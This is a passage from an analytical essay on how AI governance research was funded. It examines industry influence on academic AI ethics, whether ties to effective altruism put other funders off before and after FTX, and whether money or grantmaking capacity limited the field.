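The sample is a poor guide to people who studied AI governance, many of whom were political scientists, lawyers or philosophers. A computer scientist needed only one paper on ethics or fairness since 2015 to count as part of the ethics group. Abdalla and Abdalla warned against generalising from four elite departments. They also found that 10 of 17 opinion articles on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a financial tie, but that sample is small too.

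More importantly, they measured who had received money, not whether it changed anyone's work. They did not compare the topics or conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, and they did not claim that companies meant to distort research. They argued that researchers who need grants will drift towards questions companies like, even if nobody asks them to. That is plausible, and they pointed to evidence of bias from industry funding in medicine. But companies may also choose researchers who already share their outlook, in which case the money and the conclusions would match without anyone changing their mind.

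### The argument about academic capture

Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google for over a decade and co-founded the AI Now Institute, thought grants were only part of the problem. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argued that modern AI depends on huge amounts of data and computing power that only a few companies have. University researchers who want to work at the frontier need access to these resources, which gives them a reason to avoid offending those companies. Whittaker compared this to the Cold War, when the American military shaped university research by paying for so much of it.

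Her argument is persuasive when a researcher wants to audit a company's model, because the company can refuse access. Abdalla and Abdalla made a similar point about systems that companies protect as trade secrets. Her argument is weaker for much of the work on Dafoe's agenda. A researcher studying how past arms treaties handled inspections needs archives and a salary, and Google doesn't have to provide either.

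Disclosure solves only part of this problem. A reader who knows that Amazon paid for a paper can treat its conclusions more carefully, but can't see the projects that nobody proposed because no company would fund them. Abdalla and Abdalla wanted every researcher to publish their full funding history, and thought that people who study technology's effects on society should be financially independent of the companies. They considered company money more acceptable for purely technical problems. Financial independence would have been hard to achieve in research on governing transformative AI, which had few other funders.

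### Voluntary principles and binding rules

In a 2019 article in *The Intercept*, Rodrigo Ochigame, a former MIT Media Lab researcher, accused technology companies of promoting "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions. Ochigame argued that their money steered governance towards voluntary principles and fairness tools, and away from binding rules.

The evidence that company money steered research towards fairness is weak. Ford, MacArthur and the European research programmes also chose to fund work on bias, accountability and trust, and companies did not dictate those funders' priorities. If Facebook and Amazon had given nothing, these subjects would probably still have received most of the money.

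The evidence on remedies is better. Company money seems to have gone mostly to work that companies could choose whether to adopt, though Munich's projects on regulation are an exception. The Partnership on AI took no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition, while some of the Ford Foundation's grantees campaigned for cities to ban it. NSF and Amazon asked for tools that would help people accept AI systems, and Lütge planned to develop "ethical guidelines".

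The in-house papers on advanced AI partly fit the same pattern. Askell and her colleagues looked mainly at how companies could cooperate, and many of Brundage's proposals were steps that developers could take themselves. But *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also stated that existing regulation and industry norms were not enough, and a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to pay for that message.

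It is harder to show that any of this delayed a law. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed its AI Act, which included binding duties and some bans. The companies' spending may have weakened or slowed such rules, but lobbying is a more direct way to do so than funding a university institute.

For research on transformative AI, companies' hiring probably mattered more than their grants. OpenAI hired Brundage from the Future of Humanity Institute, and DeepMind hired Dafoe after he had built the field's best-known governance group. Both were among the few people who had spent years thinking about how to constrain such companies. Their new jobs let them see closely how a leading laboratory makes decisions, which they could hardly have done at Oxford.

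## Whether the link with effective altruism put other funders off

Research councils, established foundations and companies each had their own reasons for mostly staying out of research on governing transformative AI, but the people already in the field may also have put all of them off. In 2016 Karnofsky noted that most organisations working on potential risks from advanced AI had connections to the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, also had such connections.

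The hypothesis is that some funders would have paid for research on governing catastrophic AI risk if the field had not been linked to effective altruism. If the Ford Foundation, for example, would have turned down the same proposal from people with no such link, then the link didn't deter it.

There is little evidence that dislike of effective altruism cost the field much money before FTX collapsed in November 2022. Funders and researchers probably did fail to find each other because they moved in separate circles, and some funders may have thought that Open Philanthropy already had the subject covered.

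### What would count as evidence

The link could have kept a funder away in four ways, and each would leave different traces.

| Mechanism | The funder's position | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Distaste | It doesn't want to support these people or their ideas | A funder giving this as its reason, or a group winning a grant after cutting its ties |
| Separate networks | It never meets the applicants | Foundation staff who had never seen a proposal, or introductions that led to grants |
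| Vocabulary | It finds the proposal obscure or far-fetched | The same project failing in one wording and succeeding in another |
| Crowding out | It thinks a billionaire's foundation is already paying | Staff citing Open Philanthropy as a reason to decline, or new funders arriving when it withdrew |

Most of the evidence is indirect. Campos and Schiff, in their scholarly account of effective altruism's philanthropy, call for interviews and historical research to understand it better. Even interviews might miss a lot, because a programme officer has little reason to tell applicants that their ties to effective altruism counted against them. Researchers may also keep quiet. According to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, one AI and biosecurity researcher who criticised effective altruism's influence in Washington spoke anonymously "to avoid losing funding".

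### Distaste for the movement

A sceptical foundation could have found much to dislike about the community. Campos and Schiff trace its culture partly to transhumanism, which welcomes a "post-human" future, and to the rationalist subculture that formed around Yudkowsky's writings. They cite critics who called AI safety a "near-monoculture". Another criticism was that only a minority of the people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had a background in technical AI research.

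The effective altruism community was also close to the AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and many of the people building advanced AI had social ties to the people worried about it. Campos and Schiff compare this to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives. These ties would have bothered a foundation that wanted to limit the companies' power. The Humanity AI coalition, for example, aims to reduce wealthy developers' control over the technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025).

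A foundation could have had these reasons, but most of the first-hand criticism comes from people who were not funders. Gebru, whose institute several foundations supported, objected in 2021 to talk of AI as beyond human control. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the civil society group AlgorithmWatch, finds "gaps and weaknesses" in how effective altruism and longtermism, a school of thought concerned with the long-term future, deal with AI's social and political effects. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects an exclusive focus on artificial general intelligence. Foundation staff may well have heard similar views from their grantees, but that doesn't show that they refused anyone funding because of those views.

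The closest a funder comes to addressing this is the essay in which MacArthur's Sears treated warnings of existential risk as "ideological positions". He also planned to align MacArthur's grants with those of "like-minded funders". That phrase could be a polite way to exclude Open Philanthropy, or it could simply mean working with Ford and Omidyar. He doesn't mention effective altruism, and he wrote the essay more than a year after FTX collapsed.

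In July 2023 The Chronicle of Philanthropy surveyed what foundations and billionaires were funding in AI. The article discussed Open Philanthropy alongside Ford and MacArthur, which gave funders an obvious chance to object to effective altruism, but nobody it quoted cited effective altruism as a reason for their choices. The article divided funders by the source of their money and described technology billionaires as tending to be more hopeful about AI and other foundations as tending to be more concerned about its dangers.

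One grantee, Stella Biderman, describes foundations whose worries about reputation came from OpenAI rather than effective altruism. Biderman runs EleutherAI, a small nonprofit AI laboratory. When she asks major foundations for money, she is used to hearing "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). They feared that she too would turn a charity into a business.

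EleutherAI had grants from both Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, so sharing a grantee with Open Philanthropy didn't put Omidyar off. In 2024 Omidyar also bought a stake in Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Omidyar hoped to help keep the company to its ethical commitments. Omidyar is only one funder and both examples date from after 2022, but they are evidence against a general aversion to people and organisations linked with effective altruism.

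### Before and after FTX

If the movement's reputation kept funders away, their choices should have changed as its reputation did.

| Period | Public standing | What other funders did |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2016 | Not yet widely known | Martin, Leverhulme and Templeton funded centres that studied catastrophic risk |
| 2017 to October 2022 | Mostly good press | Large foundations built AI programmes on present-day harms; Templeton renewed its support for CSER |
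| From November 2022 | Scandal and heavy criticism | Large foundations kept to similar subjects; NSF opened a programme with Open Philanthropy |

Campos and Schiff date the name "effective altruism" to 2011. Bostrom's institute had trouble funding its preferred research before then, so the movement's reputation can't have been the original cause. Transhumanism was older, though, and could have put off some of the same funders.

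Leverhulme's award and Templeton's larger award both came in 2015, before Open Philanthropy dominated the field. This is the best evidence from timing that the link with effective altruism deterred other funders, who might have become less willing to give as the field became more closely identified with one movement and one donor. But Leverhulme had held an open competition and never had an AI programme to continue, and Templeton funded the same Cambridge centre again in 2019.

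The large foundations chose their subjects while effective altruism's reputation was good. MacArthur set out its interest in AI in January 2017, the same month donors announced the $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance. Sears presented AI as a continuation of MacArthur's long-standing interest in how technology affects the public. By November 2022, effective altruism had enjoyed "several years of positive press", according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022). The large foundations stayed away from catastrophic risk even during those years, so bad press is not needed to explain their absence.

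Press coverage of effective altruism then became more critical. Three days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Beaty and Gamboa (2022) reported in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* that the collapse had shaken philanthropy, partly because of Bankman-Fried's influence in the movement. Inside Philanthropy expected more damage to reputations than to finances. One commentator quoted in Carleton University's *What can the philanthropic sector take from the downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* thought that the movement's reckoning might be the "one bright spot" in the collapse.

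We can't tell from the large foundations whether this mattered, because they had given the field almost nothing that they could withdraw. Funders that were already involved, or about to be, are better evidence. In February 2023, three months after the bankruptcy, NSF publicly opened its safety programme with $5 million from Open Philanthropy. That year Schmidt's AI2050 programme chose Dan Hendrycks as a fellow, although, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy had provided most of the support for his Center for AI Safety. Both cases involved technical research, and a funder of policy work might have been more careful about whom it joined.

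OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, which makes it hard to compare funding before and after the collapse. Interest in AI grew just as effective altruism's reputation fell, so new money could have hidden the loss of some that would otherwise have arrived. Omidyar Network commissioned focus groups in autumn 2023 before committing $30 million to AI projects. The groups put immediate harms such as "racial bias, deepfakes and protecting IP" ahead of existential risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Omidyar had set much the same priorities in 2017, when the movement was in good standing.

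FTX therefore probably did make some donors warier after 2022, but that can't explain why so few had paid before.

### Separate networks

In 2016 Karnofsky counted Open Philanthropy's place in the effective altruism community as one of its strengths. He gave the example of his colleague Daniel Dewey, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and been a research associate at MIRI. Someone with that background could find promising grantees quickly, but was less likely to know who ran the technology programme at the Ford Foundation. Karnofsky also worried that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber", where its closest advisers and the movement reinforced its views.

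His staff requested 35 conversations with AI researchers they didn't already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had held 25 by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Most of the researchers had spent little time thinking about the risks, and those who had views were generally supportive. A few prominent people who might have been very sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations probably made the profession look more supportive than it was. Still, they suggest that outsiders were more often uninterested than opposed. The same may have been true of foundation staff, though nobody seems to have asked them in the same way.

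The foundations had closed networks too. MacArthur made its technology grants by invitation, and AI2050 chose its fellows from private nominations, so a researcher had to know the right people. The AI ethics groups that the foundations already funded were the obvious go-betweens, but they never formed a lasting coalition with the catastrophic-risk groups. Campos and Schiff think the two would have been more natural allies than the catastrophic-risk groups and the AI companies were. The disputes they describe became especially bitter in 2023. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google and warned about the technology, some AI ethics researchers asked why he hadn't spoken up when Gebru lost her job there. Gebru and others also attacked an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, even though she had been promoting "Slow AI".

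Separation has the best support of the four mechanisms, but it doesn't quite mean that the link with effective altruism put funders off. A foundation officer who never met Dafoe didn't reject him because of his associates, and might have funded him after an introduction.

### Unfamiliar vocabulary

The community used its own vocabulary and often published on its own websites. Campos and Schiff mention the term "corrigibility", which means roughly that an AI system lets people correct it, and say that people shared research on the community's forums without formal peer review. A foundation officer who looked up a prospective grantee might have found a blog post written for readers with years of background reading.

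CSER's grant applications are weak evidence that the link with effective altruism put other funders off. The European Research Council rejected its bid with "existential risk" in the title, while Templeton funded one with a blander title, but the funders and budgets were different. The council also later funded another team's project with "existential risk" in its title.

The people who proposed the Leverhulme centre used broader language, but they also promised broader research. A funder that preferred their proposal to one about extinction could have liked the language, the research or both. Vocabulary may have made first meetings harder, but there is hardly any evidence that it determined who got a grant.

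### The belief that the subject was covered

Economists call it crowding out when one funder's spending leads others to spend less. If Open Philanthropy would pay for the best research on AI treaties anyway, a foundation that slightly prefers that research to work on water shortages may still do more good by funding the work on water.

One of Open Philanthropy's own three criteria for choosing a cause was how neglected the cause was. One of Karnofsky's reservations in 2016 was that AI laboratories and researchers might pursue all the relevant angles and make his own programme superfluous. A few years later, another foundation could have looked at Open Philanthropy's grants and concluded that its own money was not needed.

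Public statements made the field look richer than it was. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) criticised the movement's leaders for announcing that donors had committed $46 billion to effective altruism. Much of that money depended on volatile fortunes, and it was to be shared among all the causes the movement supported. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy said in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it still expected to spend billions of dollars on its long-term causes over the coming decades. Open Philanthropy meant to answer questions about its own commitment, but the statement also gave other donors a reason to think the field didn't need their money.

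Before 2020, a foundation that believed Open Philanthropy was already funding the field adequately would have been badly wrong about governance, because Open Philanthropy had never made more than three grants in a year that were almost wholly for governance. There were still gaps later. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in* explains that Open Philanthropy's limited staff could easily miss individuals, urgent requests and new organisations that needed less than $250,000. In one round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $5 million to $15 million and gave over $19 million, but it still listed groups that would have received more from a larger budget.

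Crowding out also can't explain why foundations were absent before 2015, when Open Philanthropy had no programme for them to rely on. And a dominant funder doesn't always drive others away. MacArthur supplied almost half of the philanthropic money for civil society groups working on nuclear issues, yet Carnegie and Ploughshares kept funding the field.

A later dispute about conservative policy groups gives some support to the idea that Open Philanthropy crowded out other funders. Its main donor, Good Ventures, had decided that it was the wrong funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Under one of Muehlhauser's forum posts, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a reader called Good Ventures an "800-pound gorilla funder" and wanted it to be open about what it wouldn't support, so that others could adjust. Muehlhauser answered that his team had consistently helped such groups find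 money elsewhere. Other donors stepped in where the largest one stepped back, as you would expect if it had been crowding them out. But at least some of them were already taking Open Philanthropy's advice, so they were hardly outsiders whom its presence had kept away.

A large funder can also attract money from others. Coefficient Giving says it has occasionally offered to match other donations one for one. An outside foundation that knew of such an offer would have had more reason to contribute.

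Effective altruist funding could plausibly have crowded out other funders, even if none of them was hostile to the movement. But no funder is known to have said that it stayed away for this reason.

### People or subject

The foundations' missions and methods predict most of the same refusals as an aversion to effective altruism would. A funder devoted to inequality, or one that judged programmes by measurable results, would probably have declined research on AI treaties even if effective altruism had never existed. Separating the two explanations requires cases where a funder could accept people linked to effective altruism but reject their subject, or the reverse.

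The $27 million fund of 2017 comes close to such a case. One of its first grants went to the Leverhulme centre, whose partners included Nick Bostrom, probably the best-known academic associated with the fear of superintelligence. But the grant was for research on interpretability rather than catastrophic risk, whereas Leverhulme and Templeton had been willing to fund both the people and the study of catastrophic risk. In this case, at least, the link to Bostrom did not deter the donors, but they chose to fund a different subject.

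## Whether money was scarce or only funders were

From about 2017 to 2022, many people in effective altruism thought that skilled people and good projects were scarcer than money. If so, it hardly mattered that research councils and foundations stayed out of research on governing transformative AI, because existing donors could have paid for everything worth funding. Donors had in fact promised far more than they were spending. But a research group couldn't use that money until somebody read its proposal and approved a grant, and only a few people were doing that for AI governance.

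### What the surveys found

The careers charity 80,000 Hours asked leaders in the effective altruism community what was holding their organisations back, starting with 16 organisations in August 2016 (80,000 Hours, *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?*, 2017). In its next survey, leaders rated how much they were limited by a lack of suitable people at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, and by a lack of money at 1.2 (80,000 Hours, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, 2017). A year later the ratings were 2.8 and 1.5 (80,000 Hours, *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism*, 2018).

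The 2017 respondents also estimated that doubling their money for three years would let them do 28% more good, and that doubling their pool of applicants would let them do 49% more. Those averages give larger organisations more weight. Without the weighting, the figures are 36% and 48%, so smaller organisations tended to value extra money more than larger ones did.

In both years, 23 respondents said the community needed more experts in government and policy, making this the most commonly chosen skill. Only six or seven wanted such experts for their own organisation. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether the others meant jobs in government, at existing policy groups or at new groups. New groups would have needed a funder.

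These surveys are a poor guide to whether new groups could raise money. 80,000 Hours looked for organisations that already had full-time staff, so it missed anyone who had failed to raise enough to hire. Open Philanthropy supplied five respondents in 2017 and four in 2018, more than any other organisation, and staff at a grantmaker backed by a billionaire are unlikely to feel short of money. AI Impacts and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk supplied one each.

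80,000 Hours later warned that its talk of "talent gaps" had confused people. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* explains that an organisation can lack both money and people, or have enough of both and be held back by something else, such as too few managers. Several organisations in the 2018 survey were in the second position.

### Todd's $46 billion

By 2021, the debate over whether money was scarce was about donors' total wealth. Benjamin Todd estimated in *Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna ($22.5 billion) and the founders of FTX ($16.5 billion). The total had grown by 37% a year since 2015, and donors were spending about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of it.

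Todd illustrated the gap between money and people with "semi-made-up numbers". He assumed that donors could spend 2% of their wealth each year without running it down, and that they would employ 30% of the community at $100,000 each.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed wealth | $10bn | $50bn |
| Yearly income at 2% | $200m | $1,000m |
| People in the community | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them | $75m | $225m |
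| Income left over | $125m | $775m |

FTX's collapse removed more than a third of the $46 billion, leaving $29.6 billion. On the same assumptions, that would yield $592 million a year, $367 million more than the salaries would cost. Todd's conclusion therefore didn't depend on Bankman-Fried's money, but it relied on the invented 30% and on counting money for every cause the movement supported, including global health.

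A lack of wealth did not limit funding in 2015 either. Todd thought donors had committed $10 billion by then, which was more than 10,000 times what Farquhar thought the field spent on AI strategy that year.

Todd's figures also suggest that people in general weren't scarce. From 80,000 Hours' job board, he estimated that about 240 supporting jobs a year came up in its top problem areas, while perhaps 1,000 people early in their careers were looking for that kind of work. But he thought it was hard to find people who could think of large projects, run them or judge which ones to fund. He wrote that one more good grantmaker or founder could easily release millions of dollars that would otherwise stay invested. He added that money for AI safety had been spent slowly because the field, unlike biosecurity, had no existing profession to hire from.

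That October, in a talk published as 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd took back two of his own phrases. Calling the community "talent constrained" had wrongly suggested that jobs were easy to get, and "funding overhang" had wrongly suggested the same about grants. Plenty of money was available, but only for projects that met a very high standard.

Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on AI governance varied greatly with the staff time it could spare, and especially with which opportunities were "available and discovered" that year. A good project could therefore go unfunded because nobody at Open Philanthropy had come across it.

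The number of good projects is unlikely to have grown as fast as Open Philanthropy's governance grants did in 2020, so staff time and better searching probably explain much of that jump. (The dollars may have changed far less, because the 2019 grant to the Georgetown centre was probably much larger than most.)

### Groups that went short

Some governance researchers did need money. According to Seth Baum and Tony Barrett's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), by 2018 it had operated on $100,000 to $150,000 a year for several years and spent all its funds each year. Baum worked full-time, often for well below the market rate, while Barrett and the third leader, Robert de Neufville, earned most of their income elsewhere. The group still published six research papers in 2018 and ran a project to inform Congress about AI and national security, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute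 2018-2019 updates*. It then asked for $1.5 million to employ all three leaders full-time for three years, and soon received $250,000.

Baum gave four reasons why GCRI had not raised more:

- Donors prefer to give large grants to large organisations, so a small group can't get the money that would make it large.
- Few funders supported work on global catastrophic risk. NSF, for example, generally favoured risks that it considered more probable and less speculative.
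- The funders that did support such work usually paid for research on one risk at a time, whereas GCRI specialised in comparing several.
- Baum had not always been good at raising money.

More money from the same funders would not have solved most of these problems. GCRI needed a funder willing to support a small group or to pay for work across several risks.

GCRI made use of the money it did receive. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $349,000 in 2020, more than twice GCRI's entire budget for 2018. By late 2021 its budget was about $400,000, and the donor Gordon Irlam had funded much of its AI research, according to GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021). The extra money let it hire an ethicist, Andrea Owe, who contributed to three publications within the year.

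GCRI later shrank, but probably not only for lack of money. GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) announced Owe's departure, a year after de Neufville's, but the institute had enough reserves to last until early 2024 and was not raising money to expand the team. By the end of 2024, Baum was the only core team member left and had considered closing the institute. In the *2024 Annual Report* (2024), he took "full responsibility" for GCRI's size, while noting again that the field preferred work on single risks. The closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute is even weaker evidence of a money shortage, because its staff blamed the university's administration.

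The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies conflict involving AI, still lacked a secure income after receiving a large grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. In CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), it reported a shortfall and asked for at least $750,000.

Farquhar's warning of a "funding cliff" in 2018 was about this kind of trouble. Bostrom's institute avoided it because Open Philanthropy funded it that year, but the Future of Life Institute's second competition gave policy and strategy far less than its first. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the earlier winners gave up the subject as a result.

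Farquhar also thought that strategy research was short of people, which may have been connected to its shortage of funders. Few academics will spend years learning a subject if its grants last three years and nobody knows who will renew them. A lack of funders in 2016 could therefore have led to a lack of experts in 2020.

The Centre for the Governance of AI was the best-known governance group, but Townsend (2021), in *Research notes for “Beneficial artificial intelligence”*, was unsure how much good further donations to it would do, partly because he didn't know how much a lack of money was limiting it.

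### What a rejection shows

Applicants to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition asked for about 15 times what it awarded. This shows that many people wanted money, but not how many had a project worth funding or how many found support elsewhere. A funder may also reject work it thinks is good because another funder would be a better fit, or because its own staff are busy with something else. Counts of rejections also leave out everyone who never applied because no programme seemed to fit.

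*EA is vetting-constrained*, an anonymous forum post from 2019, offers two explanations for why new organisations in effective altruism struggled to get grants. Grantmakers might have thought the projects weren't good enough, or they might have lacked the time and knowledge to judge them, which made it safest to refuse.

The author, who had ties to projects seeking money, gave two examples of hurried or uninformed assessment. One grantmaker told a start-up that it lacked the expertise to judge projects on existential risk and relied more on references. Another start-up approached at least four grantmakers, three of which deferred to the fourth. The fourth put off its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and admitted that it couldn't review the application properly.

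Grantmakers who replied saw it differently. A manager of one pooled fund had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent more time on them. Someone who had made grants at Open Philanthropy thought the easy grants had already been made and that each new one took more work to find, check or improve. They suspected that lowering the standard for grants would do harm. None of these examples was specifically about AI governance, but the Open Philanthropy account is close to what Muehlhauser wrote a year later.

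The results of giving extra money to projects just below the cutoff are more informative. Open Philanthropy's 2015 contribution funded about eight such projects, and six went fairly well. The competition had apparently run out of money before it ran out of decent proposals, though most of the eight were probably technical.

The size of the available projects mattered too. *What Rethink Priorities General Longtermism team did in 2022* reports that staff found good small projects much easier to identify than good large ones. That is awkward for a rich funder with few staff, because a $50,000 grant can take nearly as long to assess as a $5 million one.

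### Why the number of funders matters

Suppose a sound research project needs $100,000 and the field has $3 million to spend. If one funder holds all the money, the project has a 30% chance of being approved. Now suppose three funders split the same $3 million, and each has a 30% chance of approving the project.

| Who holds the $3 million | Chance that at least one approves |
|---|---|
| One funder | 30% |
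| Three funders who judge independently | 1 − 0.7³ = 66% |
| Three funders who follow the same advice | 30% |

With the same total money, the project is more than twice as likely to be funded if three funders decide independently than if one decides alone. If all three follow the same adviser, its chance is no better than with one funder. If they follow the adviser half the time and judge for themselves the other half, the chance is 48%.

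Funders of AI governance before 2023 were probably partly independent of one another. Tallinn made his own decisions, while the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's public fund had closer ties to Open Philanthropy.

Having more funders also makes it more likely that one of them will fund a harmful project. If each of three funders independently has a 10% chance of funding it, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. This is a serious worry in governance, where Muehlhauser often couldn't tell whether a policy would help or hurt. And if money is scarce, a grant to one project comes at the expense of another. Extra funders are therefore most useful in the situation Todd described, where donors have more money than they manage to spend.

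Policy groups also cannot easily replace one donor's money with another's. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, argued that right-of-centre groups benefit from donors who are recognisably right of centre, and that groups working on European policy benefit from recognisably European donors.

Open Philanthropy estimated that it could typically point other donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the last ones it thought worth making. Some were grants Good Ventures had chosen not to make. Others went to groups that limited any one donor's share of their income, which created the dollar-for-dollar match described earlier.

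That kind of match is worth less than it sounds. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good in a marginal grant and 1.5 units at such a group. The new donor's dollar does 1.5 units of good. It also lets Good Ventures move a dollar from the marginal grant to the group, which adds 0.5 units, for a total gain of 2. If the group were no better than the marginal grant, the new donor's dollar would add only 1 unit, even with the match.

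Open Philanthropy also admitted that it had made a mistake by being slow to act on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that research. Governance researchers before 2020 had less protection against such mistakes, because few other funders could support work that Open Philanthropy had overlooked.

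Open Philanthropy had an interest in making this case because it wanted co-funders. It already advised more than 20 donors on AI safety and invited anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to ask for recommendations. It gave no calculation for its estimate of two to five times, which describes 2025 rather than the years before 2023. Donors who accepted the invitation would add new sources of money, which helps groups that can't rely on a single funder. They would do less to correct Open Philanthropy's blind spots, because its staff would still choose which projects to recommend.
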